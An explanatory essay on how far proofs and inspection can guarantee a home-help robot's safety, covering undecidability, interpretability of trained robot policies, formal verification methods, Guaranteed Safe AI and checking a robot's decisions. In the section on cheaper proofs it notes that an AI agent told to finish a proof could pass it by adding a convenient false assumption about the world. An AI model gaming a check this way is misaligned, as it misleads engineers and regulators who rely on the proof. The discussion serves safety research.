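The xv6 theorem has another limitation that matters more for a robot. It restricts what the system may print without requiring it to print anything, so a computer that never printed anything would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich can run the system and watch the words appear. A robot's designers can watch it fetch help in a laboratory, but not in a situation they haven't thought of. They would need to prove that help arrives, which would require assumptions about telephones, neighbours and ambulance crews.

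The argument against inspection still holds, with one correction. Inspectors examine the robot together with either a sample of environments or a written model of them. Inspection can guarantee that the robot will behave as specified wherever the model is accurate. It cannot guarantee that the model will be accurate in a particular home on a particular night, because nobody can tell by examining the robot whether the model includes every environment the robot will meet.

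This conclusion rules out a guarantee but still allows a good deal of confidence. MIRI describes formal proofs about advanced AI as "especially strong probabilistic evidence", which seems right for robots too. A proof removes whole classes of mistakes, and the remaining doubt is mostly about its assumptions, which people can read and try to check.

### The halting problem

Some researchers argue that inspection would fail even if the inspectors knew everything about the environment. They base this on a limit on what any computer can determine about programs, which goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936.

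Some programs finish and others run forever. The halting problem is to find one method that correctly determines, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Running the program doesn't solve this, because a program that hasn't stopped after a year might still stop tomorrow.

To see why no method can work, suppose that somebody has written a checker that always gives the right answer. A programmer could then use it to write a program called Contrary, which works as follows:

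1. Contrary takes the code of some program as its input.
2. It uses the checker to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own code as input.
3. If the answer is yes, Contrary runs for ever. If the answer is no, Contrary stops.

When Contrary is given its own code, it stops only if the checker reported that it would run for ever, and it runs for ever only if the checker reported that it would stop. The checker is wrong in both cases, so no checker can always be right.

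The same reasoning applies to robots. A robot could stand still while its computer runs some program P, and hit the nearest person if P ever halts. If inspectors had a method to tell whether any given robot will ever do harm, they could apply it to this one and learn whether P halts. Since P could be any program, they would have solved the halting problem, so they cannot have such a method. The environment plays almost no part in this argument, because it only has to contain a person nearby.

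Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, present a version of this as a trolley problem. A villain who claims to have reformed writes the software for a railway switch and hands over the code. A robot should release her if the software will never send a trolley onto a track where people are working, and otherwise keep her in custody. One choice is clearly right, and the robot has all the information that determines which, but no program can choose correctly in every such case.

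This problem also affects real controllers, which must produce a new command many times a second and so never run for long. Englert and colleagues show this using software that always finishes within a time proportional to the length of its input. Suppose the software reads an input of length n, runs P for n steps, and misdirects the trolley only if P has stopped by then. Every run is short, but a harmful input exists if and only if P eventually stops. So no general method can determine whether such an input exists.

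Rice's theorem (1953) extends the result to almost everything people might want to know about a program's behaviour. It covers any property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and that some programs have and others lack. No method can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has such a property. "Never commands more than a stated force" is one such property. The theorem does not apply to properties of the code itself. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives the example of whether a program's description has at most 100 states, which anyone can check by counting.

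### Why undecidability matters less than it seems

These theorems rule out a single method that works for every program, but they allow proofs about particular programs, such as the ones engineers found for seL4 and xv6. The xv6 kernel's guarantees hold no matter what programs it runs, even if nobody can predict whether those programs will halt.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, therefore recommend building AI systems from parts that engineers have already proved correct, and combining them in ways that preserve the proof. Engineers could build an unlimited number of different systems this way. A regulator could ask the manufacturer for a proof and refuse any robot that came without one, instead of having to analyse arbitrary robots itself. Checking a finished proof is routine, even when finding it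 was very hard. Englert and colleagues similarly recommend that producers supply the specification, the software and a proof that a computer can check.

The regulator will wrongly turn away some harmless robots. In the trolley story, this kind of mistake keeps an innocent engineer locked up indefinitely. Rejecting a harmless household robot deprives some people of a useful machine, which is a real loss but much easier to accept.

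The robots that defeat every inspector are also strange, and nobody has a reason to sell one that waits for an arbitrary program to finish and then hits someone. Englert and colleagues accept that such cases may be rare, but point out that "most programs" is hard to define when there are infinitely many. The theorems are more worrying if a supplier wants to hide something, since a saboteur could deliberately write code that is hard to analyse. Requiring a proof helps here as well, because the saboteur would have to prove something false.

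Another common reply is that real computers have finite memory. A finite machine that receives no new input will repeat itself forever if it returns to an earlier state, so in principle an inspector can always find out whether it stops. That makes the problem solvable, but not necessarily practical to solve. Melo and colleagues note that checking every input of L bits takes 2 to the power of L trials. For the one-megapixel camera, L is eight million, so the number of trials equals the number of images calculated earlier. Gumbau Mezquita compares this to chess, which is finite and solvable in principle, although no computer could work through all its positions.

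A proof is sometimes possible, however, even when a system has a huge number of states. *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (Gordon, 2000) mentions a system with 10¹²⁰ states that engineers had already checked automatically, using techniques that don't need to visit each state separately. Those techniques work only for some kinds of system, but designers can choose to build a robot of one of those kinds.

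Gumbau Mezquita also objects that a system that freely rewrites its own software might turn into any finite machine. Inspectors could in principle check any one of these machines, but no single method works for all of them, so they would learn nothing about later versions of the system by certifying the current one.

This is a good reason not to let a home robot rewrite itself without limits, but it does not mean a robot must stop learning before anyone can certify it. Gordon studied agents, such as planetary rovers, that follow plans with a finite number of states and adjust those plans as they learn. Gordon proved that some kinds of adjustment could never break certain kinds of safety rule, so the agent could make them without a new check. For other adjustments, Gordon devised ways to recheck only what the change had affected, one of which was up to half a billion times faster than checking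 everything again. The plans were far simpler than a household robot's policy, but the results show that learning and proof are compatible when designers restrict how the robot learns.

*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) bases a different argument on the halting problem. A moral agent has to reach a decision in every situation, in time to act on it, and nobody can be certain that a machine always will. Designers can remove this doubt by stopping the calculation after a fixed number of steps and having the robot take a simple default action. Melo and colleagues suggest a similar remedy for harmful outputs, in which a second program checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one. Both remedies need a default action that is safe in every situation, but at the bedroom door neither standing still nor pushing is safe.

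For a home-help robot, then, undecidability is a smaller obstacle than the environment. Manufacturers can avoid undecidability by building robots they can prove things about, but whatever software they choose, they cannot know who will be behind the door.

### When the policy is a trained network

Trained networks make inspection harder because engineers have very little from which to build a proof. The halting problem is not the cause. As Melo and colleagues observe, an ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each input, so its calculations always finish.

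TimSort's programmers had stated the condition they meant to preserve in the code's comments, which gave the researchers something to try to prove. A neural network's weights have no such comments. The robot policies that Grant and colleagues examined have between 80 million and 7 billion weights, which training adjusted until the robot did well. No engineer intended any particular weight to represent a person or a door, so inspectors can read every weight and still not know why the robot acts as it does.

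Exact specifications are also harder to write. Engineers can easily guarantee that a network never commands more than a certain force by adding a step that reduces any larger value to the limit. To prove that the robot stops whenever a person is in its way, they would first need to define which possible camera images show a person. Nobody can write that definition, which is largely why designers train the network instead.

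Researchers have therefore tried to work out what trained policies represent internally. Much of the work in 2025 and 2026 concerns vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Several of these models succeed more than 90% of the time on a standard set of simulated tasks. Grant and colleagues wanted to know whether the models were finding the right object or just repeating a movement towards where it had been during training.

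To find out, they recorded a network's internal activity while it carried out one task, then inserted that activity into the same network while it faced a different scene with a different instruction. One widely used model, π0.5, repeated the movement from the old task in 99.6% of 1,968 trials. Two others did so a little more than half the time. They also tried this on a real robot arm, after moving the original object 10 to 15 centimetres. In all 50 trials the arm reached for the object's old position and grasped either empty air or another block that was there.

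This suggests that the inserted activity represented a place in the workspace rather than an object. It does not prove that the policy ignores objects when nobody alters its activity, because overwriting part of a network may make the robot repeat the old movement regardless of what the rest of the network encodes. But the finding fits with other researchers' tests cited by Grant and colleagues, in which small shifts in the positions of objects cut the success rates of two models to zero and that of π0.5 to at most 38%.

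Looking inside a network in this way can already give inspectors good reasons to distrust a robot. Most buyers would have been reassured by a score above 90%, and the experiments help explain why they shouldn't be. Finding reasons to trust a robot this way is much harder. One serious flaw is enough to justify holding a robot back, but inspectors who find no flaw may simply have looked in the wrong place.

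The most encouraging recent result comes from Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the policy's activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. They named a feature, for example "gripper near the bowl", if that description was true almost every time the feature was active. They then tested the names on recordings they had not used for naming.

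When the researchers forced a single feature to stay active, the arm usually moved as the feature's name described. For 12 of 14 motion features, the share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%. The features also helped to explain failures. Suppose the gripper closes before it reaches the bowl. An observer could not tell whether the policy had located the bowl incorrectly or acted too soon. Acting too soon is the more likely explanation if the "gripper closing next" feature is active and the "gripper near the bowl" feature is not.

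An alarm based on these features separated failing runs from successful ones on π0.5 with a score of 0.991, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. An alarm that used the network's raw activity scored 0.988, so the named features added little accuracy, but they halved false alarms and gave a reason for each alarm.

Researchers disagree about how far such features generalize. Ahmed and colleagues report that an earlier study by Swann and colleagues classed at most one feature in ten as general and the rest as memorized, meaning active only in a narrow set of scenes. They attribute the low share to that study's method, which averaged the network's activity over each image and relied on a person to name the features. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) cautions that a robot can succeed at a task without any understanding that carries over to other tasks,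 so researchers should not assume that its network contains clean, separate concepts.

Even if Ahmed and colleagues are right, their method cannot yet support a guarantee about unforeseen situations. They chose the list of possible feature names before they looked at the network, so nobody would find a feature for "someone is lying behind the door" unless they had thought to list it. A policy trained only on doors may have no such feature. They also counted a run as a failure only if the robot never reached the last stage of its task. By that standard, a robot that forced the bedroom door open against the resident and put the glass of water on the bedside table would have succeeded.

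## Proofs that hold only if the world matches the model

Proofs about a robot's movements usually address one hazard at a time, such as driving into someone, and show that it cannot occur in any situation that fits the engineers' model. An example simple enough to work out by hand shows why such proofs are valuable and how they fail.

### Proving that a robot stops in time

Suppose the home-help robot drives along a corridor at up to 1 metre per second. Its engineers model the situation with two numbers, the robot's speed and its distance from the nearest person, who is standing still. They forbid any state in which the distance is zero and the robot is moving. They then have to show that the robot cannot reach a forbidden state from any permitted starting state.

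The robot's computer takes 0.2 seconds to react to a person, and the robot keeps moving at full speed during that time. The brakes then slow it by 2 metres per second every second. The distance it needs is:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

At 1 metre per second, this comes to 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45 metres. If the robot brakes whenever someone is within half a metre, it stops with five centimetres to spare. Both terms are smaller at lower speeds, so the robot stops in time at every speed up to the limit.

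Most robots are too complicated to verify with one line of algebra. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) surveys the methods engineers use instead. The main ones are model checking, reachability analysis and barrier functions.

Model checking treats the world as a finite set of states, and a computer follows every possible sequence of steps between them. For the corridor, engineers might divide ten metres into 100 cells and the robot's speed into ten levels. With one robot and one person, that makes 100 × 100 × 10 = 100,000 states, which a computer can check almost at once. If a sequence ends in a collision, the program prints it, which shows the engineers what to fix. If none does, they have proved that the robot is safe in the model. The method can also check requirements about order and time, such as "whenever the resident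 calls, the robot eventually comes", so it is well suited to checking a robot's decisions.

Reachability analysis follows a whole range of possible states at once. Suppose a robot is moving at between 0.9 and 1 metre per second, takes 0.2 seconds to start braking, and then slows at between 2 and 3 metres per second squared. It will stop between 0.32 and 0.45 metres ahead, so it cannot hit anyone standing more than 0.45 metres away. When the exact range is too hard to compute, the computer finds a larger one that is certain to contain it. If the larger range stays clear of the forbidden region, the robot does too. If they overlap, the engineers still don't know whether the robot is safe, because it may never enter the overlap. They can also work backwards from a collision to find every state in which it is already too late to avoid one.

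A barrier function assigns a number to every state, and engineers prove that the number can never rise from below zero to above it. In the corridor, the number could be the robot's stopping distance minus its distance from the person. While the number is negative, the robot can still stop in time. Under full braking, the stopping distance shrinks as fast as the gap does, so the number stays negative until the robot halts. For a *control* barrier function, engineers also prove that in every safe state at least one available command will keep the number below zero. A simple program can then block any command that would let the number reach zero.

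### How complicated a robot the methods can handle

Model checking quickly becomes harder as the situation grows, because each extra person in the corridor multiplies the number of states by 100. With five people, there are ten trillion states. Engineers have techniques for checking some systems of that size, but they still have to divide a continuous world into discrete states without losing anything important. Manganaris and colleagues consider it unrealistic in most cases to assume that this can be done.

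Reachability analysis has a similar problem. One version covers the possible states with a grid, and the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of quantities in the model. With 100 grid points for each quantity, a robot's position and speed along a line need 10,000 points. An arm with seven joints, each with an angle and a speed, needs 10²⁸ points.

If the robot's policy is a trained network, the analysis also has to include the network, because its commands determine the next state. According to Manganaris and colleagues, methods that calculate a network's possible outputs for a range of states have succeeded mostly in small simulations of quadrotors, simplified cars and similar systems. Many verification tools accept only fairly small networks with a simple structure, but the best robot policies increasingly use transformers and other complex designs.

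Researchers can also train a second network to act as the barrier function, which works better for complicated robots. But the training checks the required conditions only at a finite sample of states, so the trained network may not be a valid barrier function. For some networks, a separate program can check the conditions everywhere and either confirm the barrier or find a state where it fails.

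Engineers can avoid analysing the network by checking each command before the robot carries it out. *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (Dwedar, Hafez and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that did this with two real robots, a four-legged one with a camera and a small car without one. A vision-language model described what the camera saw, and another program turned the description into a floor plan with obstacles and safe corridors. A language model then proposed what each robot should do. Before sending a command, the system computed everywhere the robot could be over the next short interval. It sent the command only if the robot would avoid the obstacles, stay in its corridor and keep clear of the other robot. Otherwise the robot held still or stopped.

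This design is sensible because the check works the same way however the language model arrived at its proposal. But the check relies on a floor plan that another trained network produced. The researchers enlarge every obstacle to allow for errors in its position, which helps when the network puts a person 20 centimetres from where they are standing, but if the network misses the person, there is no obstacle to enlarge.

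### The same proof on a wet floor

Now suppose somebody has mopped the corridor, and the robot's wheels can slow it by only 0.5 metres per second squared. At 1 metre per second, its stopping distance is 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 metres. The robot starts to react half a metre from the resident, as before. It travels 20 centimetres before the brakes act, brakes over the remaining 30, and hits the resident at about 0.84 metres per second.

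The proof is still valid, but the engineers proved only that the robot stops in time *if* its brakes decelerate it at 2 metres per second squared or more. On the wet floor this assumption, φ, is false.

*Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) describes methods that generate a robot's plan directly from its specification and guarantee that the plan satisfies it. It notes that many of these methods assume perfect models of the robot and its environment, which do not exist in practice. A robot that follows such a plan can fail on a wet floor just as easily as one whose engineers wrote the plan first and checked it afterwards.

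The engineers can easily fix this, because everyone knows that floors get wet. They can assume a deceleration of only 0.5 metres per second squared and limit the robot to 0.6 metres per second. Its stopping distance is then 0.48 metres, and the proof covers both wet and dry floors, though the resident waits a little longer for the water. But if someone spills cooking oil and the robot can brake at only 0.1 metres per second squared, it needs 1.92 metres to stop, even at the lower speed. The engineers can always make φ more cautious, but only up to a point, and only about conditions they have thought of.

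Caution can also make the robot less useful. Suppose the engineers did think of the bedroom door, and wrote a model in which a person may be lying behind any closed door. If the forbidden region includes pushing a door against a person, the robot must find out what is behind a door before opening it. The proof would cover the resident who has collapsed, but the robot could not bring water to a resident who is merely asleep unless the engineers gave it a way to check the room without opening the door.

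A robot can also make φ false by doing its job. If it spills the water it is carrying, it will have to brake on a floor that is no longer dry. In *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, Quartey (2026) makes trust depend on whether the robot understood the request, whether its internal picture of the world still matches reality, and whether its actions had the intended effects. Quartey's system predicts how moving an object will change a three-dimensional scene, then corrects the scene using what the robot observes, so that the next plan starts from an updated picture. This addresses changes that the robot intended or can see, but a spill is unintended, and the robot may not see a film of clear water on a pale floor.

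### A sensor that makes the same mistake every time

*Anytime-Valid Sequential Verification for Sensing-Efficient Robot Navigation under Perception Uncertainty* (Korchi and Waga, 2026) reports a simulation in which a false assumption had measurable effects. A disc-shaped robot crossed maps made of half-metre cells, some of which contained obstacles. Each scan gave the robot a number for every cell it could see. These numbers averaged +1 for occupied cells and −1 for free ones, but random noise made any single reading unreliable.

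The robot therefore kept scanning until it had strong enough evidence that every cell it was about to enter was free. It added up the readings for each cell, giving them less weight if the sensor was noisy, and moved only when the totals fell below a threshold. On a map of 512 by 512 cells, the threshold was about −15.5. At the highest noise level in the main test, each scan of a free cell added about −1.4 on average, so the robot typically needed about 11 scans of a cell before entering it. Korchi and Waga proved that this rule keeps the chance of a collision during a mission to at most 5% if the errors in successive scans are independent and the noise has the assumed form.

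When those assumptions held, the robot completed all 324 test missions without a collision, using an average of 123 scans per mission. A comparison robot that always took four scans at each position also completed every mission, but it needed 224.

The researchers then gave the sensor a persistent bias, so that its readings for a given cell tended to be wrong in the same direction. The robot never hit anything, but it completed none of its 54 missions. In 52 it stopped after reaching the limit on scans at one position, and in the other two it failed to find a route. The comparison robot completed 30 of the same missions and collided in seven.

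The bias defeats the method because the errors in repeated scans no longer cancel out. If the readings for a free cell are one unit too high, they average zero, and the robot can scan the cell indefinitely without gaining evidence that it is free. The opposite error is more dangerous, because if the readings for an occupied cell are more than one unit too low, they average less than zero, and with enough scans the robot will become confident that the obstacle isn't there.

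The method deserves credit because its robot stopped where the comparison robot sometimes crashed. But the proof cannot explain the absence of collisions, since its assumption was false. The robot also had fewer chances to collide because its missions ended early, after an average of 77 scans, compared with about 191 at the same noise level in the main test. Stopping would be a poor result for a home-help robot on its way to someone who had fallen.

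The simulation shows that a robot can go from completing every mission to completing none when a single line of φ becomes false. The obstacles were stationary, and the robot always knew its exact position. The simulation didn't measure how often real sensors have such a bias, though dirt on a lens or a glass door could plausibly cause one.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) is the most ambitious proposal for using proofs of this kind. They want developers of safety-critical AI systems, including household robots, to provide quantitative safety guarantees, which they think testing alone cannot supply. In their approach, a world model describes mathematically how the system affects the outside world, and a safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a certificate, which other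 people can check, that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

The world model is thus φ, and the safety specification is ψ. The guarantee may be absolute, or it may only set an upper limit on the probability of harm, such as one collision in a million hours.

One argument for the proposal is that testers can miss a serious fault, and that their results apply only if the robot will be used in conditions similar to the tests. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with the history of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. They also point out that engineers need a world model to verify outcomes, which are what the resident cares about, because without one they can verify only how a system's outputs depend on its inputs. Regulators could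 inspect and dispute the assumptions, and developers could reuse much of the work for the next robot.

The world model also doesn't need to predict everything. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Nora Ammann, distinguishes an exact model from a sound one, whose implications are all true. In the corridor, engineers can't predict where the resident will step, but they can write a model that allows the resident to move in any direction at up to 1 metre per second. The robot takes 0.7 seconds to stop on a dry floor, in which time the resident could walk 0.7 metres towards it. If it starts to brake at 1.15 metres instead of 0.45, it will stop before they meet, however the resident moves within the speed limit. This answers the objection that unpredictable humans make proof impossible.

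Critics reply that writing a sound model of the world is the hard part. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used program for testing software, objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal has only moved the problem "around a bit". Somebody still has to show that the model matches the real world closely enough, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time listing the dangers and examining each one directly. Andrew Dickson makes a similar point in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* about the lander that delivered the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers had a guarantee that its software would run correctly, but none about the physical process of landing.

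Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a household robot whose specification requires it to do chores, move safely around people and ensure that no harm comes to them. Their entry for its world model lists the layouts of homes, the tasks to be done and constraints on the robot's behaviour, but not people. A robot with that world model could not predict whether anyone would come to harm. The entry is only a sketch of a few lines, though, and their driverless car example does include models of humans.

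They anticipate the objection and give three replies. First, the world model can include uncertainty about itself. If it is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a guarantee proved for n steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million and the robot takes ten steps a second, that lower bound is 96% over an hour but falls to 42% over a day. The robot may be much safer than that, because an error in the model need not hurt anyone. The larger difficulty is finding ε, because engineers can estimate how often floors are wet but have no basis for a number that covers events nobody has thought of.

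Their second reply is that an AI system can threaten humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably. If a system can do that, they argue, it must be possible to build accurate models of the world. This may be a good argument about very powerful AI, but it doesn't help with household robots, because a robot can push a door against a person with a broken hip without having a plan or an accurate model.

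Third, they argue that the objection applies to every method, since any strategy for making AI safe depends on beliefs about the world that could be wrong. They add that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. I agree that every strategy depends on such beliefs, but some depend on far fewer than others. A weak motor, for example, limits the robot's force in every home, and engineers need to be right only about the motor. A world model does make beliefs explicit, but only those that somebody wrote down. A proof about the bedroom door also depends on the belief that the model leaves out nothing important, and writing that belief into φ would not help anyone check it.

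Some simple models work surprisingly well. The reply to critics describes a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The ball's contact with the soft rubber of the bat was the hardest thing to model, but adding three imaginary springs made the model accurate enough for the robot to beat most human players. The researchers had no proven limit on the model's error. Designers of a table-tennis robot can accept an approximation that is usually close, because the robot only loses a point when its model is wrong.

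Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding a £59 million programme based on these ideas. Dalrymple originally directed the programme, which aimed in part to show AI systems controlling real physical processes with quantitative guarantees. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), ARIA announced that it would put more effort into general tools for modelling and proof instead of specialised AI systems that use them. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical applications and committed £22 million to eight projects, mostly on proving that software and hardware are secure.

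The results ARIA has described so far do not yet extend to household robots, and the tools are still in development. One team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. ARIA attributes its change of direction to the speed of AI progress and does not report that modelling physical systems proved too hard. The programme therefore gives little evidence about whether anyone can write a sound model of a home.

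### What cheaper proofs change

Until recently, the labor of writing proofs was reason enough not to expect many for robots. AI is quickly reducing that labor. Verifying the seL4 kernel took about 25 person-years, whereas Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified the smaller xv6 kernel with AI agents in 102 days. ARIA is funding tools that it hopes will let many agents produce proofs even faster and on a much larger scale.

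Agents will probably also make many proofs about robots much easier to find. This may reduce some of the obstacles that Manganaris and colleagues describe, although an easier search does not guarantee that a short enough proof exists.

But making a proof easier to produce does not make φ true. A theorem about a robot starts from assumptions about the physical world, such as "the brakes achieve at least 2 metres per second squared", whereas a theorem about whole numbers depends only on how mathematicians define them. The program that checks the robot proof takes the braking assumption as given, so it would accept the proof whether the floor was dry, wet or covered in oil.

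Making proofs easier to produce could even make false assumptions more common. Any proof becomes easier if the engineers assume more, and if φ contradicts itself, they can prove anything. An agent told only to complete the proof might therefore succeed by adding a convenient assumption about the floor. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 revised plan for ARIA's programme, Ammann recognises that as proof becomes easier, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Part of the programme therefore aims to help people examine those assumptions, for example by showing them edge cases and counterexamples.

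Engineers can also use quick proofs to make φ weaker and easier to check. They could work out how slippery a floor can be before the proof fails, rather than assume it has good grip. For a robot that travels at 1 metre per second and brakes half a metre from a person, the proof holds if the robot can decelerate at about 1.67 metres per second squared or more. The installer could measure this in each home, and the robot could test it with a gentle brake at the start of a journey. The engineers could repeat the analysis for every assumption in φ, and again after each software update, which was impractical when each proof took years.

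The measurement would still describe the floor only when someone took it, and the resident might mop it afterwards. Agents could also look for things missing from φ, and one might well suggest that a person could be lying behind the bedroom door. The engineers could then add the person to the model and change the robot's behaviour before anyone got hurt. But they would have to look at homes to learn whether the model was still missing something.

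## Checking the robot's decisions instead of their results

Engineers cannot write down everything a home may contain, but they know a good deal about how a robot chooses what to do, since they built it. Some researchers therefore propose proving that the robot always picks the best option according to the information it has, rather than proving that its actions turn out well. Both the information and the choice are inside the robot's computer, so engineers could check this without a model of the resident's home.

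Bostrom and Yudkowsky similarly propose verifying what a machine is trying to do. Inspectors might confirm from its design that it searches for solutions people would call ethical, without knowing which solution it will find.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky admit that this kind of guarantee is awkward to offer the public. They imagine an engineer who has no idea how a new aeroplane will fly, or even whether it will flap its wings or inflate itself with helium, but who promises that the design is "very, very safe". Few people would board it. Still, they find it hard to see what other guarantee anyone could give for a general intelligence that works on unforeseen problems.

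Bostrom and Yudkowsky add that people need a way to tell a trustworthy assurance from mere hope. They count an assurance as trustworthy only if it comes from a procedure that never declares a machine safe unless it is. The aeroplane engineer has no such procedure. Bostrom and Yudkowsky don't supply one either, and they have far more capable machines in mind than a home-help robot. But researchers in Liverpool and Bristol have developed ways to check the decisions of simple robots, and their results give some idea of how useful this kind of assurance is.

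### Beliefs, goals and plans

In *Verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) split the robot's software into two parts. One controls continuous movement, such as steering, and engineers analyse and test it in the usual ways. The other makes the high-level choices, and programmers write it in terms of beliefs, goals and plans. A belief is an entry in a list of supposed facts, and it may be false. A goal is something the program has to bring about, and a plan specifies what to do given certain goals and beliefs. In one of their examples, a program has the goal of eating and believes that it has money but no food, so it goes to a shop, buys food, goes home and eats.

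Under this definition, a robot is trying to help somebody if helping them is one of its goals and it is carrying out a plan to do so. Engineers can check both conditions in the program, regardless of whether they think machines have minds.

The method then has four steps:

1. The engineers write the decision-making program and list every belief that can reach it from the rest of the robot.
2. A model checker runs the program on every combination of those beliefs, each time new ones could arrive, and looks for a choice that breaks a stated rule.
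3. If the engineers know something about the world or the rest of the robot, for example that the motors obey commands, they add it as an explicit assumption and derive further conclusions.
4. If they change the program, they repeat the check. If they learn more about the surroundings, they revise only the assumptions.

In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Dennis gives the example of a robot with just two plans. The first is to stop if it believes there is an obstacle, and the second is to follow a path if it believes there is one. The engineers want to show that whenever the robot believes there is an obstacle, it tries to stop. The four cases to check are no obstacle and no path, an obstacle alone, a path alone, and both together. The robot behaves correctly in the first three, whichever plan takes priority. But if the programmer has put path-following first, a robot that detects both will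 follow the path towards the obstacle. Dennis says this is typical of the errors the method finds.

Real decision-making programs have more beliefs than this, but the number stays manageable because they seldom use exact sensor readings. The program for the home-help robot might receive the belief "someone is close" rather than a distance of 0.47 metres. Fisher and colleagues used the method on a program for steering a satellite, and found that it could try to send the satellite to two places at once if a request to move elsewhere arrived while the satellite was returning to its proper path.

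The method therefore works well for one kind of unforeseen situation, a new combination of familiar events. The checker tries every combination of the events on its list, so nobody has to imagine an obstacle on a path or a badly timed message to a satellite.

Engineers can undo this advantage if they shorten the list of combinations to save time. Dennis describes a cruise-control program with four possible beliefs: that it is safe to accelerate, that the car has reached its speed limit, that the driver is braking, and that the driver is accelerating. This gives 16 combinations each time the car acts, and the full check took 32 minutes. When the researchers assumed that drivers accelerate only when it is safe and never press both pedals at once, the check took about eight minutes. They then removed a feature that let the software overrule a driver who accelerated unsafely. The full check rejected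 the changed program, but the shorter one passed it because its assumptions excluded drivers who accelerate unsafely.

### What the guarantee covers

The rule that matters most to Fisher and colleagues is that a robot should never adopt an intention if it believes that carrying it out will lead to something bad. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, explain how this differs from an ordinary safety proof:

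- An ordinary proof shows that, at every moment, nothing bad happens.
- Their proof shows that, at every moment, the robot believes that nothing bad happens.

A robot can make the right decision given what it believes and still have bad effects. Fisher and colleagues write that any guarantees are "about the autonomous system's decisions, not about its overall effects". For a robot that searches for survivors after an earthquake, they verified that it believes it can leave an area only if it believes that it has found someone or that the area is empty. If its sensors miss a survivor under the rubble, it will leave that person behind. In their view, the robot is still correct, because it made the best decision it could with the information it had.

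They call a robot "innocent" if it causes harm without knowing of the danger, as opposed to one that knew and went ahead. The distinction doesn't lessen the harm to an injured resident, but after an accident it helps engineers decide whether to repair the decision-making program or whatever supplied its beliefs. It also addresses the public fear of robots that set out to hurt people, against which few safeguards would help.

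Fisher and colleagues defend the narrower guarantee partly by comparing robots with people. Analysts of aircraft safety usually assume that a pilot with the right information will act to keep the aircraft safe, and they rarely examine that assumption. When the pilot is a program, engineers can examine it, and in this respect they can know more about the program's intentions than anyone knows about a human pilot's. Fisher's team wrote a decision-maker for an unmanned aircraft and verified that it followed three of Britain's Rules of the Air, including the rule that an aircraft should turn right when another approaches head-on.

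The comparison with people also exposes a weakness, because the checker tests whether the robot's choices fit its beliefs without testing whether those beliefs reflect the evidence. Fisher and colleagues consider that people behave safely if they use all the information they have and competently make the safest decision they can. A human carer who had called out, heard nothing, and then found the bedroom door unusually hard to push would stop and wonder why. The home-help robot's microphone and force sensor detect the same silence and resistance. But if its designers gave the decision-making program only the beliefs "door open" and "door closed", neither clue will reach it, and the robot will pass the check and push the door.

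The designers could add the beliefs "nobody answered" and "the door is hard to push". The checker would then try the combination that occurs on the night of the fall, even if no designer had thought of it. It would report a fault only if somebody had also written a rule against the robot's response, such as "never push hard after silence". So the check can apply a sensible general rule to cases nobody thought of, but it cannot add beliefs to the list.

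By Bostrom and Yudkowsky's standard, checking the robot's decisions gives trustworthy assurance about what the robot is trying to do, but not about whether it is safe. Fisher and colleagues would probably agree, since they pair this check with a separate analysis of how accurate the robot's beliefs are. That analysis has to account for homes, floors and residents, so it brings back the problem that checking decisions was meant to avoid.

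### Robots that predict what will happen to people

Bostrom and Yudkowsky wanted a safe machine to work out the consequences of its actions, which a robot with ready-made plans does not do. Winfield, Blum and Liu built a simple robot that does, described in *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014). Its "consequence engine" is a simulator that runs every half second and predicts where the robot and any people nearby will be ten seconds later. It has time to simulate about 30 actions in each round.

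They explain the idea with a robot and a human who are both heading for a hole. The robot scores each outcome for danger, with 0 for safe, 4 for a low-speed collision and 10 for a fall into the hole:

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Go straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Go ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the human would be equally safe whatever the robot did, the robot chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the action least dangerous to the human. Here it moves ahead and to the right, and bumps into the human before she reaches the hole, whereas a robot that only avoided collisions would have let her fall.

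The researchers tested this with small wheeled robots and an imaginary hole 60 centimetres square. A second robot stood in for the human. It could not detect the hole, but it steered away from obstacles, so the first robot could rescue it by getting in its way. The first robot succeeded in every run.

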